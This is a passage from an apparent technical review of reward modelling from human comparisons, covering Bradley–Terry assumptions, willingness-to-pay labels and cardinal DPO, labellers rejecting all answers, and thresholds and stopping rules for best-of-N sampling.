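| Training pairs | Llama, win rate | Llama, length-controlled | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, length-controlled |
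|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2,000 high-quality | 6.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 2,000 low-quality | 7.6% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Full dataset | 16.8% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.1% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than the effect of the gap between the two answers. Their results hardly support the slight effect. High-quality pairs gave better results for Mistral but worse for Llama, and the differences were at most 1.3 percentage points. The standard errors for the models in the first and last rows of their table range from 0.4 to 1.3 points.

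The experiment was also unlikely to detect an effect. The two answers in each pair had the same rating, so the choice between them was probably close to arbitrary. Llama did worse after training on either set than before. A better test would keep the gap between answers large, and compare pairs of excellent and good answers with pairs of poor and terrible ones. The invariance proof doesn't predict the result of this test, because a network also generalises from the text of the answers.

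### Uses that depend on the level

Many systems have to decide whether a single answer is acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists checking whether a response is safe to display among the routine decisions that need fast, well-calibrated models, and includes reward models in this group. Suppose a company shows only answers that score above zero. With the re-centred scores, it would show the low-dose ibuprofen answer (+0.5) and block the good stain answer (−0.5). Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the answers to both prompts have the same set of scores.

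Converting the score to a probability doesn't tell us how good an answer is either. For a score of +0.5, σ(r) is 62%, which is the chance of being preferred to an answer that scores zero. The comparisons don't show how good the zero-scoring answer would be.

By contrast, an outcome reward model, which Lambert also describes, does learn a level. Developers train it on answers that they have marked as correct (z = 1) or incorrect (z = 0). In its simplest form, the loss for one answer is

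−z log σ(r) − (1 − z) log[1 − σ(r)].

Each answer contributes to the loss separately, so adding a constant to every score changes the loss. If 80% of answers of a certain kind are correct, the score that minimizes the loss for them is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

Developers also use reward models to select training data. If they generate ten answers to each prompt and keep the best one, they use only the score differences within each prompt. If they keep the top 10% of answers across all prompts, the result depends on c(x), so they may discard every answer to one prompt and keep poor answers to another. Filtering pairs by the gap between their scores avoids this problem, although the gaps can still be inaccurate. When Pang and colleagues sorted pairs this way in their own training method, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 7.1%, compared with 14.4% when they used the gaps between the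 original ratings.

A developer can use the average score to track progress as long as the prompts and the reward model stay the same, because c(x) cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. If the average rises from 1.2 to 2.0, the answers have improved by an average of 0.8 points on that model's scale, assuming that a point is worth the same on every prompt. The new average doesn't show whether the answers are good enough. If the developer changes the prompts or retrains the reward model between measurements, the average can rise even if the answers haven't improved.

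The level also matters when a policy's actions affect which situations arise later, as when an assistant's answer influences what the user writes next. Suppose a developer scores each turn of a conversation separately and trains the assistant to maximise the total. One assistant solves a problem in a single turn, for a total of +2. Another takes four turns, each scoring −1, for a total of −4. Adding 3 to every score leaves all the comparisons within turns unchanged, but the totals become 5 and 8, so training would now favour the slower assistant. If c(x) varied by topic, training could also favour steering users towards topics with high scores.

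Some changes to the rewards are harmless even in tasks with many steps. The best known is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is any function of the situation that equals zero once the task has ended. As Skalse and colleagues note, this never changes which policies are best. Over a whole task, the added terms come to

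[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total shift depends only on the starting situation, which the policy can't change, so it plays the same role as c(x) does for a single answer. Adding 3 points per turn, however, makes the total shift depend on the number of turns. A developer can avoid this problem by having labellers compare complete conversations that begin in the same way, which leaves only one constant undetermined for each starting point.

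### When choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

Everything so far assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test of this assumption, based on the log odds log[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that one option beats another. If A beats B with log odds of 1, and B beats C with log odds of 1, then A must beat C with log odds of 2, which is a win rate of 88%. More generally, the log odds must add up to zero around every loop, such as A to B to C and back to A. Otherwise, no set of scores can reproduce the choices exactly.

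Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, training on enough data finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence. Pairs that appear more often count for more. If each answer has its own score, the fitted model matches each answer's overall win rate against the opponents it faced, but may get individual pairings wrong.

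Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, every answer wins half of its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If labellers never compare A with C, the model ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

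More data does not remove the error that arises when choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that followed the model, then added preference loops that violated it but left the best-fitting scores unchanged. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores moved closer to the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for choices that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for choices with loops.

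The way developers create pairs affects whether the model fits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it fits if the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from two independent sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times as common it is among winners as among losers. For example, an answer four times as common among winners scores log 4, or about 1.39. The model may fit poorly if developers write each winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are not independent.

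Even when the model fits, limited data may not determine the differences that matter later. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is high when the training comparisons cover the distinctions in the test data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. A model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, had the lowest connectivity and ordered 75% of the test pairs correctly. A model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82%. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

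A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the scores measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers labellers who pay only partial attention and rely partly on defaults, such as a preference for short answers. A consistent default fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose the very good stain answer deserves a lead of 1 point, but a hurried labeller notices only half of this lead and gives the other answer a 0.8-point bonus for being shorter. The better answer is then 0.3 points behind and wins only 43% of the time. Without further assumptions, comparisons can't separate an answer's value from the labellers' habits and attention.

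### Questions that comparisons can and cannot settle

The answers below assume that labellers compare only answers to the same prompt.

| Question | Can comparisons settle it? |
|---|---|
| Which of two answers to a prompt do labellers prefer? | Yes |
| How large is the difference between them? | Only with an assumption about the noise |
| Did labellers choose on quality or out of habit? | No |
| Which policy is best on a fixed set of prompts? | Yes, if the comparisons cover the answers the policies give and a point is worth the same on every prompt |
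| Has a model improved on the same prompts? | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Does a model answer medical questions better than cleaning questions? | No |
| Is this answer good enough to show to a user? | No |
| Which answers are the best 10% across all prompts? | No |
| Which first step in a long task leads to a better result? | Only if labellers compare complete attempts from the same starting point |

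## Weighing a gain on one prompt against a loss on another

Comparisons can identify the best policy for a fixed set of prompts only if a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt, and they give no evidence that it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. Model B wins on two prompts because its spelling and style are better, while model A wins on the third, a medical prompt, because it avoids a dangerous error. If avoiding that error is worth 100 units and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, model A is far better overall, even though it wins only one comparison out of three.

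This gap is separate from the missing level, which makes no difference to the choice of model on a fixed set of prompts. Multiplying the scores for a prompt by a positive number w(x) leaves every winner in place, but it can change which model is best. If we multiply the medical scores by 0.001, model A's advantage shrinks from 100 to 0.1, and model B's combined advantage of 0.4 is now larger. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all possible models the same way exactly when

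r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x).

The shift b(x) can differ between prompts, but the positive multiplier a must be the same for all of them.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer most prefers among those available. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose training can produce only two models, which differ on just two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical prompt, and the second gives the better answer to a style prompt.
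2. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better. One cares more about the medical prompt and wants the first model. The other cares more about the style prompt and wants the second.
3. Each developer labels a set of comparisons. Every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so their labels are identical.
4. The algorithm receives the same data from both developers and must pick the same model for both. One of them gets the wrong model.

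More comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too. The theorem applies to RLHF, DPO and any future method that uses the same kind of data.

It shows that such methods can fail, but not that they often do. It also depends on a conflict between prompts, since both developers would be happy with a model that gave the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts by tracking 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

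The penalty for straying from the starting policy creates a trade-off even for a network of unlimited size, because it limits how much the policy can change in total. If a developer gives prompt x the weight w(x), the best policy under the penalty is proportional to

π₀(y | x) exp(w(x) r(x, y)/β).

In the ibuprofen example with β = 1, the best policy gave the more dangerous answer 27% of the time. With a weight of 5 on that prompt, it would give that answer 0.7% of the time. The comparisons don't show which weight the developer would want.

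### Consistency is not importance

Whitfill and Slocum object to weighing gains against losses with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts win rates into distances. They argue that a win rate measures how consistently people choose, which can be very different from how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. If both win rates are 99%, the model assigns both pairs the same gap, log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 points.

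The less important correction can even count for more. Suppose a medical error is so obscure that the correct answer wins only 60% of the time. The correct answer then leads by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, so correcting the spelling counts about 11 times as much as correcting the medical error.

Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a win rate. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs. But a better estimate of the win rate would still measure how consistently evaluators prefer one response to the other.

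When people disagree, win rates also hide how much the choice matters to each of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that win rates don't determine which of two answers benefits people more on average, even for a single prompt. Suppose an answer about headaches includes a warning for people on blood thinners. The warning makes the answer 10 points better for the quarter of users who take them, but 0.69 points worse for everyone else because it adds length. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group almost always picks the answer with the warning, and the others pick it a third of the time. That answer therefore wins half of its comparisons, as it would if nobody cared either way, even though it is about 2 points better on average.

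Halpern and colleagues describe results for rewards between 0 and 1, where η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. When η is large, Bradley–Terry training without a penalty can produce a policy whose average reward is about 1/η of the best possible, or less. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee an average reward within a factor smaller than about η/2 of the best possible. The bounds grow with η because people who respond sharply choose almost as consistently when the difference in reward is small as when it is large.

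Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals how preferences are distributed across the population. This would not help with the two developers in the proof, because they would agree on both comparisons.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrow their remedy from economics: labellers state their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Unlike a rating scale, money has equal units, so a $5 improvement is worth as much as five $1 improvements.

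The reward model then learns to predict the payment m instead of just the winner, by minimising

[r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − m]².

Whitfill and Slocum prove that this finds the best available model if the payments are accurate and cover all the answers, and a dollar is always worth the same to the labeller. They also adapt DPO to fit its implicit rewards to the payments, and call the result cardinal DPO (CDPO).

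Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments to test the method. The pairs of answers came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Some judgments used a reference improvement worth 1 unit instead of money. The labellers said that stating a value made each task roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Their judgments matched about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

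One pair with a high value, 6.34, compared a full answer about data structures with a reply containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a low value, 0.13, contained two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". These values are sensible, but they don't show that labellers can separate importance from obviousness, because the better reply is also much easier to pick in the first pair.

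Whitfill and Slocum then checked whether a model could predict the payments for new pairs. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92% lower than ordinary DPO's. The payments therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn and that DPO does not recover from the winners alone. But CDPO had an advantage in this test because it was trained to minimise this error.

They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model must be wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument fails because the model describes the noise in people's choices between the same two answers, and doesn't restrict how differences in quality are distributed across a dataset.

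### Training on payments

The first of three training experiments used two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge which model they preferred overall. They also compared the answers to each prompt and stated payments. Training had only to decide how much weight to give each model. CDPO favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. (They add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when a labeller had no preference.)

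This experiment is the most direct evidence for payments, since the theorem is about the preference between models and the experiment measures that preference. It also suggests that comparisons alone are usually enough in such simple cases. The advantage of payments may be exaggerated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

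In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers. The CDPO model was trained on the exact difference in reward between two answers, while the DPO model was trained only on which answer won. The CDPO model's average reward was 50% higher, and it was better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model was after 14,000. This shows how much perfect strength labels would help, but people's labels are imperfect.

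The third experiment used the real payments to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. The first five rows of the table show how often each method's implicit reward was higher for the preferred answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
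| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on substance and worse on style, which fits the theory. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it won about 55% more often than DPO, although both models lost nearly every time. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

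These results are fragile. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars, and most of the accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a weaker penalty for straying from the reference model, accuracy on all pairs was 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO, but with a stronger penalty it was 34% for both. The higher win rate on Arena-Hard is encouraging, but a win rate doesn't measure how important the extra wins were.

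### Problems with stated payments

Payments measure how much better one answer is than another, but not how good either one is. A labeller might pay $50 to replace "safe at any dose" with "safe at low doses", because the change could prevent a serious bleed, but the better answer is still wrong. Training on payments would push especially hard towards that answer because the improvement is so valuable. b(x) remains free in the equation for equivalent reward functions, so payments leave the level of each prompt as uncertain as comparisons do.

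The payments were also hypothetical, and labellers usually had no personal need for the answer. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found little difference between real and hypothetical payments. If labellers exaggerated every payment by the same factor, training would still favour the same model, because the factor would only change *a*. Uneven exaggeration is more harmful. A labeller might name a huge sum for any safety improvement because a small sum would seem callous, or name a small sum for a risk that only other people face.

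Another difficulty is combining payments from different labellers, since some people name larger sums than others. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of those payments. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem requires the same constant for the whole dataset, and this method uses a different one for each labeller.

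Suppose one labeller states payments of $20, $40 and $60, and another states $0.20, $0.40 and $0.60. After the division, their payments are identical. This is a useful correction if the first labeller is richer or just likes large numbers, but a mistake if the first labeller understands the medical risks better, or judged medical prompts while the second judged style. We can't tell from the training data which explanation is right, because each example has a payment from only one labeller.

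Finally, the payments reflect the labellers' priorities rather than the developer's, which are the ones the theorem concerns. A developer who already knows that medical prompts matter most could give them more weight in training. This would be cheaper than collecting payments but less precise, because some differences between answers are trivial even on a medical prompt.

### Other signals of strength

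Many labelling projects already record the strength of a preference by asking whether an answer is slightly better, better or much better. Graded comparisons recover more information in personality questionnaires, but their benefit for reward models has been uneven. Meta's developers used the grades to train the reward model for *Llama 2* (2023), requiring a larger gap in score for stronger preferences, which improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference. They removed this requirement for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew.

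*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to use the grades. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Requiring larger gaps for stronger preferences also gave 91.5, while multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade gave 92.7. Agreement between labellers on the grades was at first only 0.489, where 1 is perfect, but rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying labels and unclear cases.

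Developers can also let the model learn how large a gap each grade represents. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that this reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 with a plain Bradley–Terry model to 282. The average gap in favour of the wrong response also fell by 87%, though part of this drop may reflect a smaller scale of scores, since the method penalises large thresholds. The method had the highest RewardBench average in only three of six settings when compared with methods whose gaps or weights were set by hand.

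Researchers can also infer how strong a preference is without asking the labeller. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes response times as essentially free to collect. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested three signals of strength by training reward models to score two responses further apart when the preference between them was stronger. Using agreement between labellers as the signal raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry training. Using stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did not help.

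Agreement has worked as a signal, but that doesn't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection, because agreement is another measure of consistency. Labellers would also spot a trivial spelling error quickly and unanimously. Grades come closer to measuring importance, but labellers can use "much better" for both a livelier poem and a correct dose, and a weight of 3 instead of 1 can't represent a 500-fold difference. Accuracy on these benchmarks can't show whether a signal measures importance either, because a trivial pair counts as much as a vital one.

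### Reasons to keep ordinal data

A developer may not need to know how much each win matters if they are content to count every conversation equally, which is more reasonable for a tool that suggests party games than for one that answers medical questions. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue for judging models by win rate. They prove that only forms of win rate both favour preferred answers and weight prompts and answers by how common they are. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, and both results imply that any weighting by importance must come from outside the comparisons.

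Importance also doesn't matter when a system generates several answers to a prompt and returns the best. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model then only has to put the answers in the right order. The system chooses an answer for each prompt separately, so a gain on one prompt never causes a loss on another.

A more general argument for comparisons is that they are often much less noisy than numerical judgments, as *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports from experiments on a variety of tasks. A companion analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), shows that, with enough judgments, the better format depends on the noise in each and the range of quality, not on the number of items. The practical advice is to try both formats on a few items whose true values are known, but such values rarely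 exist for importance. More data would reduce random noise in payments, but ordinary comparisons would not supply the missing weights, however many were collected.

The extra effort is a weaker objection. If payments take 6–10% longer than comparisons, 25,000 payments take about as long as 26,500 to 27,500 comparisons. The greater risk is that labellers' payments are systematically wrong, which more data would not correct.

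Ordinal data can also show importance if labellers compare improvements instead of answers. For example, a labeller could choose between correcting a medical error on one prompt and fixing the spelling on another. The two developers in the proof would disagree about this choice, so their data would no longer be identical. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, these rankings determine how large each difference is relative to the others. Labellers would not have to name a price, but they would have to read two prompts and four answers for each judgment.

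## Recognising when no available answer is acceptable

Payments and graded comparisons can show how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is good enough to use. This matters in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Comparisons are enough to rank the answers, but the top-ranked answer may still be unacceptable. If a model writes 32 answers to a question about warfarin and ibuprofen and all of them are dangerous, the user receives the least dangerous one without any warning.

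### How extra samples let bad answers through

A developer can add a threshold so that the system returns an answer only if its score is high enough. But scores contain errors, and best-of-N tends to select the answers whose errors raise their scores the most. Suppose every answer to a prompt is bad and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 5% for one answer and 81% for 32.

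More samples also give the model more chances to write a good answer. Suppose 1% of its answers are good and always score higher than the bad ones, and each bad answer has a 5% chance of passing. The chance of accepting a bad answer from N samples is then 0.99ᴺ × (1 − 0.95ᴺ), which rises from 5% for one sample to 58% for 32, then falls to 13% for 200.

Real reward models don't always score good answers above bad ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that the spread of the scores can matter more than their average. Suppose the scores of correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A few samples help, because correct answers score higher on average. With many samples, the highest score probably belongs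 to a wrong answer, because wrong answers have more extreme scores. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the turning point is roughly

N\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. In this example, N\* is e², or about seven answers. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, using problems from mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the wider spread.

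Automatic checkers have a similar weakness. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked experts to re-examine solutions to mathematical problems that a checker had passed. When a model needed two attempts to produce a passing solution, 28% of the passes were false, rising to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Repeated failure suggests that the problem is too hard for the model, so a rare pass is more likely to be a checking error. For example, if a checker passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of its passes are false when half of the solutions are correct, but 49% are false when only one in 20 is correct.

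### Letting labellers reject every answer

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds an outside option to the usual comparison, so labellers can either pick an answer or reject them all. It treats rejection as one more item with its own utility, C(x), which is the standard an answer to prompt x must reach. This standard can be higher for a factual question than for a poem. As in Thurstone's account, the labeller picks the item with the highest utility at that moment.

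If the noise in each utility follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, the choices follow a multinomial logit model. This model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two items. Let R be an answer's utility minus C(x), so that the outside option has a score of zero. With two answers, the probabilities are

P(A) = exp(R_A) / [1 + exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)],

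P(neither) = 1 / [1 + exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)].

Dividing P(A) by P(neither) and taking logarithms gives R_A = log[P(A)/P(neither)]. Adding a constant to both answers' scores would change P(neither), so choices that include "neither" determine the absolute level of the scores, while ordinary comparisons do not. Rho and Lee count an answer as acceptable if its score is positive.

The table applies the formula to two invented prompts.

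| Prompt | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday message | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Find a legal deadline | 12% | 6% | 82% | −1.92 | −2.61 | 0.69 |

On each prompt, two-thirds of the labellers who pick an answer pick A. Ordinary comparisons would therefore look the same for both prompts, but the rejections show that both birthday messages are acceptable and neither legal answer is.

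The reward model learns by maximising the probability of the labellers' choices. When a labeller rejects both answers, training lowers both scores. When a labeller picks answer A over answer B, training raises A's score by more than it lowers B's, whereas ordinary comparison training changes both scores by the same amount in opposite directions.

### Stopping early or giving no answer

Rho and Lee use these scores to decide when a system should stop generating answers. The procedure has four steps.

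1. Generate a small batch of answers and score them.
2. Compare the highest score so far with a threshold.
3. If the score is above the threshold, return that answer and stop. Otherwise, generate another batch.
4. If the budget of N answers runs out, return the best answer anyway, or decline to answer and perhaps pass the question to a person.

A developer who mainly wants speed can set the threshold at zero. For reliability, Rho and Lee raise the threshold as the number of answers grows. They first look for hard prompts, on which fewer than 5% of the model's answers seem to score above zero, and collect the scores of the answers to them. If F(r) is the share of these scores at or below r, the threshold τ for N answers solves

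F(τ)ᴺ = F(0).

For example, if 98% of scores are at or below zero, a single answer has a 2% chance of passing a threshold of zero, and the best of 32 answers has a 48% chance. To keep the chance at 2%, the threshold for 32 answers must be at about the 99.94th percentile. Checking after 16 answers and again after 32 raises the overall chance to about 3%.

This calibration relies on the reward model to identify the hard prompts. If the model consistently gives positive scores to bad answers on some prompt, that prompt will not count as hard, and the higher thresholds may not catch the mistake.

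### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method with Gemma-3-270M, a very small language model, which they trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and generated two continuations for each. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the outside option had a score of zero. To simulate a labeller's choice, they added Gumbel noise to all three scores and selected the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

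With ordinary best-of-N, false acceptances (bad continuations that the reward model scored positively) rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. The average true score also rose. The higher count doesn't necessarily mean that accepted answers became less reliable, because with more samples, more prompts have at least one answer that passes.

The table compares best-of-32 with the two versions of the stopping rule, each using up to two batches of 16. The paper describes 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000.

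| Method | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Share of good answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 210 | 74 | 95.4% |
| Rising thresholds, for reliability | 63 | 548 | 65.7% |
| Threshold of zero, for speed | 225 | 73 | 95.4% |

The rising thresholds reduced false acceptances by 70%. Rho and Lee call the loss of quality negligible, since the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But a system that declined to answer below the threshold would withhold about a third of the good answers. The version designed for speed cut the average time by more than 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but did not reduce false acceptances.

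Best-of-32 also selected 177 bad continuations with scores below zero. The table doesn't count them as accepted, but an ordinary best-of-N system would return them, for a total of 387 bad answers. Refusing to return answers with negative scores would therefore prevent nearly half of these failures.

The experiment shows that a reward model can learn an acceptability threshold from choices so noisy that the simulated labellers would accept one of two completely negative continuations 42% of the time. But the program generated the choices from the same logit model that Rho and Lee then fitted, so the experiment could not test whether people choose this way. The standard was also the same for every prompt. Labellers can judge sentiment from the text alone, but not whether an answer about ibuprofen is true. The results are therefore weak evidence about factual or medical questions.

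### A standard that moves

Real labellers' standards change over time. Chatbot Arena lets voters say that both answers are bad, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million of the site's votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

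In the logit model, a rise from 15.5% to 23.3% lowers both answers' scores by about 0.5 points, if we count ties as acceptances. An answer that scored +0.3 under the earlier standard would score −0.2 under the later one.

The same voters became stricter over time, and newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rose as AI models improved. Across the whole platform, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the average model from the end of the period would be expected to score 78% against the average model from 2023. A developer who looked only at rejection rates would have missed this progress. Using votes on other unchanged models to correct for the drift in standards reduced the average monthly rise on a model's own pairs from 1.40 to 0.19 points.

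Standards also differ between people. A score near zero can mean that every labeller is undecided, or that half find the answer clearly acceptable and half find it clearly unacceptable.

Labellers may also choose "neither" for reasons unrelated to quality. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) models people who opt out because a choice is difficult, which they are most likely to do when the options are equally attractive. A labeller who sees two excellent answers might therefore reject both. A separate button for ties should help, but ties also need careful interpretation. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predict draws better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does.

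### Rebalanced data and near-copies

Developers often rebalance a dataset in which one outcome is much more common than the others. When labellers have an outside option, rebalancing moves the zero point. Suppose labellers reject both answers in 82% of a dataset's comparisons, as on the legal prompt, and choose the left answer in 9% and the right answer in 9%. If the developer resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third, every answer's score rises by log(0.82/0.09), or 2.21. The better legal answer's score rises from −1.92 to +0.29, so the answer now counts as acceptable.

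Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing and treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs more training. Their formula for the bias also implies that a developer who knows the original shares can correct it by subtracting the shift. Discarding the rejections altogether, as HelpSteer2-Preference did with its "neither is valid" labels, removes the information about the answers' absolute quality.

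The logit model also assumes that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" should split the votes of cat lovers, but the model predicts that "dog" will lose votes too. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on sets of four answers, one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller ones from GPT-4. The reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. If 70% of people prefer the fuller kind, their choices are split among three answers, so each gets only about 23%, compared with 30% for the short answer.

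Near-copies can also distort the acceptability threshold. Suppose half of the labellers would accept a certain answer. If the labellers see it alone, its score is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. If they see two near-identical copies, each gets 25% of the choices and a score of log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. With four copies, each score falls to −1.39, although the answer is just as good.

Rho and Lee consider the independence assumption tolerable for their purpose. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it by having language models choose among three answers. A near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it copied, but this changed the odds by only about 10%. Within a single prompt, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. Answers from the same model may be more alike than those in the test. Showing labellers one answer at a time would avoid the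 problem but would turn the choice into a yes-or-no rating.

### Stopping rules that cannot refuse

Several newer methods use reward scores to decide when to stop sampling, but most compare each answer only with others to the same prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) proposes stopping when another answer is unlikely to improve the score enough to justify generating it. The method compares each answer's score with an estimate of the 99th percentile of scores for that prompt, rather than with a fixed threshold, because typical scores vary widely between prompts. It matched the reward of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers.

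*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also converts scores to percentiles. It calculates that an ideal rule that generates one answer at a time needs (N + 1)/2 answers on average to match best-of-N, or 16.5 when N is 32. These methods save computation, but an answer at the 99th percentile can still be dangerous if all the others are.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that stops before extra samples become harmful. It sorts the scores for a prompt into two overlapping groups, treats the higher-scoring group as correct, and estimates the turning point N\*. In their experiments, the rule improved accuracy on datasets where large N was harmful. But N\* depends only on differences between the groups, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. If every answer is wrong, the rule still treats the higher-scoring group as correct.

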